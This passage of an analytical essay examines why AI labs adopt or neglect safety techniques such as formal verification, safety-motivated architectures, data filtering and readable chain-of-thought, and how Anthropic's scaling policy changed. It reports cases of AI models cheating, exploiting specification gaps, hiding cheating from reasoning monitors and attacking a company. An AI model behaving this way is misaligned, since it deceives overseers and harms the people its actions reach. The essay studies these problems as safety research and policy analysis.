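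Frontier models then improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. He cancelled a competition to fund a team that would train AI for this kind of work because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the same abilities, as he explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The agency moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the existing ones continued. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had relied on the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which turned out to be wrong.

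Nora Ammann took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, she judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting the code in Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

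In effect, ARIA dropped the gatekeeper, which would have changed how labs deploy their models, and kept the open-source toolkit, which labs can use or ignore. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the lack of agreement, and doesn't say that the mathematics failed. This is only weak evidence that inconvenience held gatekeepers back, because nobody had shown one working for a general-purpose model.

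### Cheaper proofs, difficult specifications

Proofs about ordinary software have worked for years on a small scale. Ammann cites seL4, the verified core of an operating system. It withstood sustained attacks when a US military research programme tested it on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the human effort needed for a proof has tended to rise steeply with the size of the software.

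AI has changed how much work it takes people to write proofs. By late 2026, AI models were writing many machine-checked proofs, including proofs of new mathematical results. Nobody has to trust the model that writes a proof, because a separate program checks every step. Dalrymple and colleagues say such a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, which people can inspect themselves. A lab could therefore accept a proof from a model it suspected of being misaligned.

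AI is also making verifiers easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built one, called vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code. It came second in the 2026 contest, solving 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track against the winner's 3,164, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. But like the other entries, it was verifying small networks.

In the contest, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, in some cases because the tool failed to supply a valid counterexample. The tools don't yet have to output proofs that another program can check, though the organisers hope to require this eventually. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computer chips round their results, so a verified property may not hold when the model runs.

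A proof of the wrong statement is of little use, however easy it was to produce. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a function that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in order. The AI could write a function that always returns an empty list and prove that it meets the specification, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Someone would soon notice this omission, but an omission in a specification of acceptable chatbot behaviour might be discovered only after the model had exploited it. As Ammann observes, when AI does more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people still have to understand and check.

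### Where labs use proof

Labs do use formal proof where the specification comes with the task. The specification is the theorem itself in mathematics, and in programming it can be a statement that new code behaves exactly like the old code it replaces. In a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a lab can reward a model during post-training whenever a proof checker accepts its work. Dalrymple told ARIA that frontier companies are eager for difficult new training tasks of this kind. A proof must cover every case, so a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of software tests.

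This use of proof fits the pipeline because it adds a source of rewards to one stage, makes models better at work that customers pay for, and gives nobody a say over the release. The model learns to prove things about mathematics and software, but this doesn't prove anything about the model itself. Labs have given less attention to proofs about AI systems. Delaney and colleagues found only two papers on safety by design, the category that includes such proofs, among the 80 they examined.

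### If proof were a condition of release

A lab that had to prove its model safe before releasing it would probably need a different network, since even the small transformers in the contest needed simplifying. It would probably also need a training method that favours provability over performance. Post-training would become more awkward because a proof applies to one set of weights, so the lab would have to redo at least part of it after each adjustment.

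Whoever wrote the specification would have a veto over releases, and they might not work at the lab. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation, and they put the burden of proof on developers once a system is dangerous enough. Unlike an interpretability gate, this would move some power over releases from the lab to regulators and the public.

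A gatekeeper that checks outputs would be much less disruptive. It would run during serving, as a classifier does, without changes to the model's weights. A lab could also try it on one product and withdraw it. This version of formal verification fits on most of the four questions, but labs can't use it widely because they lack specifications.

Labs' willingness to use formal verification is easier to judge from the software around a model than from release decisions, because it is much easier to specify what that software must do. A lab could ask for proof that an AI agent cannot leave the part of a computer assigned to it, or that no employee can copy the weights without a second person's approval. As AI makes such proofs easier to produce, labs that do not use them will find it harder to argue that formal verification is too difficult.

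## Why do labs seldom change architecture or pretraining for safety?

Several safety proposals besides formal verification would also require labs to change architecture or pretraining. Some researchers want networks whose workings are easier to trace. Others want to train networks so that engineers can remove dangerous knowledge from them, or to build systems that predict events without pursuing goals. As far as outsiders know, no frontier lab has released a flagship model designed in any of these ways. The cost of a redesign can't fully explain this, because labs do redesign their networks to make them cheaper or more capable.

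### What a new design costs

Researchers try a new design on small models first, because a failure there costs little. They then train larger ones to see whether the benefit remains. Small tests can't show for certain what will happen at full scale, where training may become unstable for the first time. A flaw may not appear until the lab has paid for weeks of computing.

Current hardware also favours current architectures. AI chips are fast at multiplying large, full blocks of numbers, and engineers have spent years tuning software to run the operations in today's networks efficiently on those chips. A design that needs fewer calculations can still take longer to run if the chips handle those calculations inefficiently.

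Suppose a safer design is 5% less efficient, so that a dollar of computing buys only 95% as much useful work. Suppose also that the current design would cost $1 billion to train and $3 billion to serve over the model's lifetime, and that the new one has a 10% chance of failing halfway through training. These figures are invented, but they give a sense of proportion:

| Extra cost of the safer design | Calculation | Amount |
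|---|---|---|
| Training an equally capable model | $1 billion ÷ 0.95 − $1 billion | $53 million |
| Expected loss from a failed run | 10% × half of $1.053 billion | $53 million |
| Serving the model | $3 billion ÷ 0.95 − $3 billion | $158 million |

A 100-day training run would also take about five days longer, which matters to a lab racing its competitors. Even so, Anthropic accepted a larger overhead for its early classifiers, which increased the compute needed to serve a model by nearly a quarter. But it could switch off or replace the classifiers, whereas a lab can't remove an architectural change from a finished model.

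### Networks with simpler circuits

OpenAI has studied one of the more radical alternatives, training networks in which most weights are zero. In an ordinary, or dense, network, each neuron connects to many others, and a single concept may be spread across many neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

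The team then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without hurting its performance. The remaining circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models of comparable quality. The quotation-mark circuit had nine connections. One neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and a later part of the network copied the right kind to the end of the text.

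The researchers could also use a circuit to predict mistakes. They found that one model judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long enough list would dilute that average and fool the model, and it did. Long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability.

But the sparse models took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At that rate, the $1 billion run would cost at least $100 billion. The team also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny fraction of the number in GPT-3. Gao and colleagues write that such models "are unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

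They hope to use sparse models as research tools instead. One idea is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations, so that researchers can study something like deception in the sparse model, which they can read. Other researchers have built on the work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, unlike weights in dense models. All of this is still the first stage of uptake, which is study. It has gone no further because no lab could afford the design at frontier scale, so we don't need a theory of organisational inertia to explain it.

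### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Filtering the pretraining data is much less drastic. The lab searches its collection of text for dangerous material, such as detailed work on pathogens, and removes it. It then trains the usual network in the usual way, with the same chips and software. But the lab has to decide what to remove before pretraining, and if it removes too much or too little, it can't fully correct the mistake without repeating pretraining.

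Filtering pretraining data is appealing because a model can't easily be made to reveal what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning filtered models to restore the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted better than models with other protections in every comparison but one. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't change their scores on questions related to biological threats, but it weakened safeguards that the researchers had added after pretraining. Combining filtering with one of these safeguards gave stronger protection than filtering alone. However, filtering can't stop a user from pasting a dangerous document into the prompt.

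This kind of protection matters most to labs that publish their weights, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without classifiers. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, faced this problem in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a Reuters report, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would advance the limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks. On its test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

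The cut is real but modest. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement over that model and released the rest. Much of the remaining improvement probably comes from general programming skill, which customers want.

Moonshot also may not have changed pretraining at all. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as a post-trained successor to Kimi K3, built on the same base. If that is right, the company probably filtered only the data for its later training, which would have cost far less than filtering the original data and pretraining again.

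### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. Another approach lets the network learn dangerous material but confines it to a part that engineers can later delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the basic method. Ordinary training nudges every weight in the direction that would improve the network's prediction. Gradient routing multiplies each nudge by a mask:

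change in weight = −learning rate × mask × gradient

A weight's gradient measures how the prediction error changes when that weight changes. In the simplest case, the mask is 1 for weights that a given text may change and 0 for all others. For a text about pathogens, the mask might be 1 only in a small section set aside for biology, so the rest of the network learns nothing from that text.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) applied a version of this during pretraining to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. It did less damage to the model's other knowledge than filtering did, and it handled labelling mistakes better. In a related experiment with artificial bilingual data, little of the unlabelled content leaked into the weights the researchers meant to keep. According to the paper, the extra computing the method requires is worthwhile only in some situations.

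*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds a small module for each sensitive subject. The lab can switch the modules on or off when it serves the model, so one training run produces roughly the same results as five runs with differently filtered data. A lab could give vetted biologists the biology module and everyone else the model without it. Anthropic uses classifiers to make a similar division between Mythos and Fable, but both products contain the sensitive knowledge.

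Both methods require pretraining from scratch, which is a serious obstacle. Jin, Ma and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory avoided it for mixture-of-experts models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026). These models contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers took finished models and copied the experts that were used more for dangerous text than for ordinary text. During further training, dangerous text could change only the copies and ordinary text only the originals, while the router learned to send each kind of text to the corresponding experts. They then deleted the copies and used a conventional unlearning method to remove the dangerous knowledge that remained.

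On Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion parameters, deleting the experts lowered the score on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 points and changed the score on a general knowledge test by less than 3. After a further 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning, the hazardous biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the best competing method, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. Guessing would score about 25%, since the test is multiple choice with four options. However, standard fine-tuning is a milder challenge than a determined attempt to teach the model biology again.

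This is the most practical of the architectural proposals because it lets labs make the change in an extra stage after pretraining, rather than before it. A lab can try it on a copy of a model it already has. It has not yet been tested on the largest models, such as Kimi K3, which is also a mixture-of-experts model and has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 times as many as Qwen3.5. The paper appeared only in October 2026, so it is too early to draw conclusions from the fact that labs have not adopted it.

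### An AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, would change what an AI system is built to do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI becomes a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to act on the world. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals of its own and very limited means to act. It would form theories that explain what it observes and use them to answer questions with probabilities. If asked whether a drug would damage the liver, it would estimate the probability but have no preference about whether the drug was approved. The design should also let people question an answer step by step. The paper concedes that agent-like behaviour might still emerge in subtle ways.

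Labs would find it very hard to replace their own models with Scientist AI, because they increasingly sell agents that carry out tasks. They could much more easily add it as a guardrail at the serving stage. It would estimate whether another model's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if the risk were too high.

Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that LawZero had a formal safety case for the guardrail by July 2026. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe under stated assumptions, so it can't replace measurements on a large trained model. Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million to LawZero, according to PR Newswire's Chinese-language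 press release *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺*. Even the full amount would pay for less than a third of the $1 billion run imagined above.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

A lab can also protect safety by declining to change its architecture. Today's models solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can do only so much computation in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in for the next step. Staff or another AI can read these notes too, and sometimes find a plan to cheat. The notes aren't a complete record, but they helped investigators reconstruct how OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

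Writing out every reasoning step in words is slow. Several experimental designs instead let a model pass its internal numbers from one step to the next. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes this as trading a readable chain of reasoning for efficiency. A milder design, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, sends the same token through some layers more than once. If a network has 100 layers and repeats 50 of them once, it does 150 layers' worth of computation before it writes anything, without adding weights.

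*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025) calls readable reasoning a fragile opportunity for safety. Its signatories include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It recommends that labs consider how development decisions affect readable reasoning, but a lab can do this and still choose a method that makes reasoning less readable.

OpenAI seems to have done roughly that. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the company had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model Astra. Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026) reported that the technique made the model more efficient at a time when many businesses were complaining about the cost of frontier AI. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI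 security/safety to date". Other critics worried less about Astra itself than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further.

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed the 2025 paper. Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence, but replied that its depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which would still leave it dependent on written notes for hard problems. He and his colleagues said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. If so, OpenAI gave up some efficiency for safety, though outsiders can't tell how much. Pachocki also said that strengthening chain-of-thought monitoring was a core goal of the company's research, but that goal sets no limit on how much recurrence a later model may use.

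Astra's reasoning did become less informative. Its system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the written reasoning contained incriminating information about misbehaviour less often than in earlier models. But recurrence may not be the main cause. Pachocki had predicted that monitoring would get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) partly supports his prediction. It found that models reason better without written steps when their pretrained versions have lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Perplexity falls whenever a lab gets better at pretraining. However, some architecture changes had the same effect. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they scale.

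Anthropic has reported a similar trend. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In response, Anthropic has put more effort into monitoring activations directly.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less honest without removing it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes an experiment where the training process had access to the model's written thoughts and could influence them. The share of cheating attempts that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without that access, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. Google ran this experiment on a small scale, outside the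 training of any product.

Labs have largely kept written reasoning, but this is weak evidence that they would make sacrifices for safety. Written reasoning also makes models much more capable, so labs would have wanted it even if nobody monitored it. Researchers are already proposing ways to repair reasoning that has become harder to monitor, and these fit the pipeline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra post-training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's answer. It improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning they had deliberately degraded.

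### When the new design is also cheaper

Labs sometimes change architecture despite the cost and lost skills. Several have moved to mixture-of-experts models, and OpenAI added recurrence to Astra. Both changes required new software and trials at increasing scale. Labs made them because the new designs promised more capability for the money, as we would expect if customers' wishes guide their spending.

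The comparison isn't quite fair to the labs, because the safety designs were not equally ready. Weight-sparse models are too expensive to be practical, Scientist AI has not yet been shown to work at scale, and the best evidence for removable experts is only two months old. Data filtering is the exception, since it works with existing networks and had good experimental support by 2025. But a lab that keeps its weights private can get much of the same protection from a classifier, without removing knowledge that legitimate users need.

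Capability changes are also easier to judge than safety changes. Engineers can train a small model and see fairly soon whether its perplexity has improved, but they have no equally simple measure of whether a design is safer. Such a measure may be emerging for readable reasoning, because OpenAI's study relates perplexity to what a model can do without writing its reasoning down. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks every frontier lab to publish that relation for its own models. With those figures, outsiders could begin to tell how much of a loss in readable reasoning comes from a new architecture and how much would come with any better pretrained model.

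## What do labs' publications and safety frameworks show about their priorities?

OpenAI's limit on recurrence in Astra was a single decision and may not be representative. Labs' public research papers and safety frameworks allow a broader comparison. A lab's papers show what it studies, which is the first stage of uptake. Its safety framework shows what it has promised to do, which is the third stage and occasionally the fourth.

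The techniques rank differently in labs' publications than in their safety frameworks. Interpretability was the second most common subject in the best-known count of labs' safety papers, but Anthropic's policy attaches no threshold to it. This suggests that if labs neglect interpretability, they do so in their decisions rather than in their choice of research topics. Classifiers had no category of their own in the count, but they are the only one of the five techniques that the policy commits Anthropic to keep running.

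### Eighty papers

Delaney and colleagues collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on technical ways of making large-scale accidents or misuse unlikely. They counted a paper as a company's if it appeared on the company's website or if its first author gave the company as an affiliation. They found 80 papers, read the titles and abstracts, and put each paper in the category that fitted it best. They then used a language model to check their choices.

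Faulty code had made their first version leave out some relevant papers, so they issued a correction in September 2024. The corrected counts are:

| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
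| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Deliberately misaligned models | 1 | 1% |
| Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

Each paper accounts for 1.25 percentage points, so robustness and safety evaluations differ by one paper. The gap between human feedback and safety by design is much too large to be due to chance in how the papers were categorized.

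The categories match the five techniques only roughly. Human feedback includes preference fine-tuning, but also debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Debate was not yet ready for real products. Research on classifiers would mostly fall under robustness. Safety by design includes formal proofs and more speculative ideas, such as building an AI that closely copies the human brain.

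The counts at the top and bottom of the table are what we would expect if labs studied only what fits their pipelines. Interpretability is the exception, with almost twice as many papers as robustness, even though a release gate based on it would be disruptive.

Much of that research came from Anthropic, which published 12 of 17 interpretability papers according to a passage that seems to be left over from the uncorrected version. If all 17 are among the final 19, Anthropic published between 12 and 14 of them, and the other two companies together published at most seven in 31 months. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's history and values may explain this better than commercial incentives do. Either way, the pattern resembles that of the drug companies that researched gene therapy but often had no product to sell.

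### Newer counts

The 80 papers are now dated, because the period they cover ended before Anthropic described its first Constitutional Classifiers and well before labs used probes to screen customers' requests.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, extended the record to March 2025 and added Meta and Microsoft to the same three companies. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI, published since January 2020 by the five companies and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, of which 383 had an author at one of the companies.

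The companies' research increasingly concentrated on testing and on what Strauss and colleagues call alignment, which covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from feedback. Both kinds of work come after pretraining. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes uses or business risks, such as medical advice, persuasion, misinformation and copyright. The universities' share was only slightly higher, at 6%.

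Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company gains little by publicising harm from its own product. They criticise Anthropic in particular for promoting its interpretability research without investing proportionately in research on safeguards for deployed models, even as it reported that people had used Claude for recruitment fraud and malware. This criticism fairly describes what Anthropic published but is less reliable about what it was building. Anthropic's classifiers are safeguards for deployed models, and the company used them on live traffic while they were still expensive to run, although they were aimed at weapons rather than fraud.

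The companies' publications also influence what other researchers study. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' generative AI papers averaged about 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers, after dividing credit for joint papers among the institutions involved. Researchers elsewhere may therefore be less likely to work on a technique that the big labs don't write about.

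Updating these counts by sorting titles has further problems. Anthropic publishes many alignment results only on a separate website, so a search of its main research page misses them. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which makes safety look like a smaller share of its output. Because labs seldom reveal how they make their best models more capable, outsiders can't calculate what share of the work on those models goes to safety.

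Counting papers can also miss a change of purpose, since a team could publish the same number of interpretability papers while pursuing a different goal. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of understanding networks completely. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, including detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding out why models misbehaved in real incidents.

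### What labs keep to themselves

Some safety research is never published, so it doesn't appear in publication counts. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts of this from current and former staff. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished, and that much of this work concerned practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company did publish most of its research on existential risk. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he met resistance when he tried to publish work that drew attention to such risks.

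The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Two researchers at Anthropic described a freer system, in which teams weigh whether publishing a result is worth the effort of writing it up.

Labs probably leave safety research unpublished mostly for ordinary reasons. Writing papers takes time, and a paper explaining how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. Delaney and colleagues think this second reason makes robustness research especially likely to stay private, so their count of published papers probably understates labs' work on classifiers.

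Suppose a lab completes 20 interpretability projects and publishes 80% of them, and completes 40 classifier projects and publishes 20%. Outsiders would see 16 papers on interpretability and eight on classifiers. They would conclude that the lab cared twice as much about interpretability, even though it had completed half as many interpretability projects.

*On closed-door AI safety research* also raises the possibility that a lab that discovers a safety technique too expensive to use might keep quiet about it to avoid criticism for not using it. The missing papers would then be about the most disruptive techniques. This is speculation, and there is at least one counterexample. OpenAI published its work on weight-sparse networks, including how much more computing they need.

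Labs also have reasons to publish safety research whether or not they use it, such as recruiting. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it after hearing this from a few people. Amodei sees this as a way to spread good practice through the industry. Recruits' interest also rewards labs for research that impresses potential employees, and Delaney and colleagues expected interpretability research to impress them.

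### The February 2026 rewrite

A safety framework is better evidence than a paper of what a lab is prepared to do, because the lab has told the public what to expect. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once contained an unusually strong promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

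Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that unconditional commitment. It separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

For models that could help someone with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promised to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". It recommended some more expensive measures but said it could not commit to following such recommendations alone. For models that could automate AI research, it recommended that developers protect the models' weights against the best-resourced attackers, including those backed by leading states, and adopt controls that would stop even a company's own chief executive from using a model to cause a catastrophe.

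Anthropic made a firm promise about a protection it already ran and turned protections that would disrupt its staff's work into recommendations. But convenience does not explain all of its choices. Its plan for models that could automate research includes alignment assessments that use interpretability, extensive monitoring of its internal work, and projects to explore much stronger security.

One of these security projects was meant to find out how Anthropic's staff would work on isolated networks, a disruptive change. The company put easier changes first but did not abandon this one. In May it postponed the project's first phase by four and a half months to concentrate on a long list of smaller security improvements, which it expected to do more good. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation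 would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

Anthropic justified the rewrite by citing a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while less careful companies continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

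Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such an argument, it will delay if necessary to match their protections. If just one competitor introduces a much better protection, Anthropic will try to match it, provided that this takes no more cost or effort than it took the competitor, but it doesn't promise to delay a release.

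Critics can reply that these commitments would be weakest in the situation people fear most, a close race with a careless competitor. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to know whether one of the conditions applies. The policy is also in some tension with Amodei's account of how good practice spreads. If competitors tend to copy a responsible company, a costly promise by Anthropic could improve the whole industry, and that is a reason to keep it. Amodei accepts that commercial competition can also discourage good practice, so the disagreement is partly about which force is stronger when the promise becomes expensive.

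However, the old commitment may have been weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could always revise the policy, and did so when it no longer thought the promise wise. In an October blog post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with taking bold stands that required substantial sacrifices and with building a relatively strong safety culture, but considers that culture still inadequate.

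On 30 November 2026, nine months after the rewrite, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In April, Anthropic had added a sentence to its policy clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Amodei describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. The pause is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety without a rule requiring it. It is weaker evidence about what the company will do next time, because Anthropic also decides when a voluntary pause ends.

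### What the current policy can stop

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still the current version on Anthropic's website on 2 December. It treats the five techniques as follows:

| Technique | Named? | Required? | Able to stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference fine-tuning | No | No | No |
| Classifiers | Yes | Yes, for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Indirectly; such a model needs protection at least as strong as the first Constitutional Classifiers |
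| Interpretability | Yes, as part of alignment assessments | Partly; Anthropic plans to use it on models that could automate AI research, without a standard for the results | No |
| Formal verification | No | No | No |
| Architecture changes for safety | No | No | No |

The first row shows that a lab can depend on a technique without putting it in a policy. Anthropic would train its models to be helpful and harmless even without a rule, because it could hardly sell them otherwise.

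The wording for classifiers is also much easier to check than the wording for interpretability, because staff can count blocked attacks. Anthropic promises only that alignment assessments will be "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability", which both an honest team and a lax one could claim to have done.

Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, records that the company had only moderate confidence in the interpretability part of its alignment assessments, but high confidence in the rest. One reason for the lower confidence was that the interpretability work on a new frontier model might not be finished before the model's initial release. A lab can't require a test before every release if it expects to release some models before the test is finished.

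But Anthropic had expressed the same moderate confidence in its automated system for attacking classifiers, which it finished early. Anthropic has retired the alignment goal, but its July policy still lists interpretability among its plans. The policy describes that list as a summary of commitments made elsewhere, so it is unclear how much of the interpretability commitment remains.

Formal verification is absent from the policy, but Anthropic has worked on related ideas. Its *Frontier Red Team* page features research on using language models to verify ordinary software. The company has also built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. This check would help reveal whether an intruder had tampered with a model, but it wouldn't show that the original model was safe. Anthropic stopped calling it "provable inference" to allow for methods other than proof.

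Even classifiers don't automatically determine whether a model is released. Anthropic's experts write a regular risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether its argument is adequate. If the argument depends heavily on the claim that competitors' models are at least as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose the company's directors, must also approve it. External reviewers sometimes assess the report and publish their criticisms, but they can't stop a release.

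Interpretability has a limited role in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). The report's argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings rests on eight claims, one of which is that the models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic gives four arguments for that claim, and the interpretability evidence is part of one of them, the alignment assessment. The other three rely on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and the details of how Anthropic trained the current models. A worrying interpretability result would weaken the case, but the company could still decide that the other arguments were enough.

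Earlier versions of the policy were closer to a system of gates. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began asking staff to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous level of ability. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. This objection to fixed thresholds is reasonable and applies to behavioural tests as well as to interpretability. The change also leaves more to the judgement of the people who want to release the model.

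### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European code

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar choices in their 2025 frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised that April, required sufficient safeguards before the company deployed a model with a high level of dangerous ability. An internal group reviewed the safeguards and made recommendations to the company's leaders, who made the final decision. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable protections. Ten months later, Anthropic rewrote its own policy for a related reason.

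Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, called for a safety case before the external launch of any model that reached a critical level of ability. For models that might deceive their developers, it proposed automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning, while acknowledging that more capable models might need other methods. Both companies asked for enough safety but let their staff decide how to provide it, and neither required an interpretability finding or a formal proof before release.

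GovAI points out that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary but gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

The code's safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, gives examples of suitable protections, such as filtering training data, screening inputs and outputs, and fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests. It also lists techniques that give strong quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, which is close to what supporters of formal verification want. The examples include making a model's written reasoning more transparent, but not interpretability.

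A company that signs the code must choose protections that suit the risk, but it doesn't have to use every technique on the list. It may release a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable under the criteria in its own framework. So the code can require a company to hold a model back, but the company largely decides how much risk is too much.

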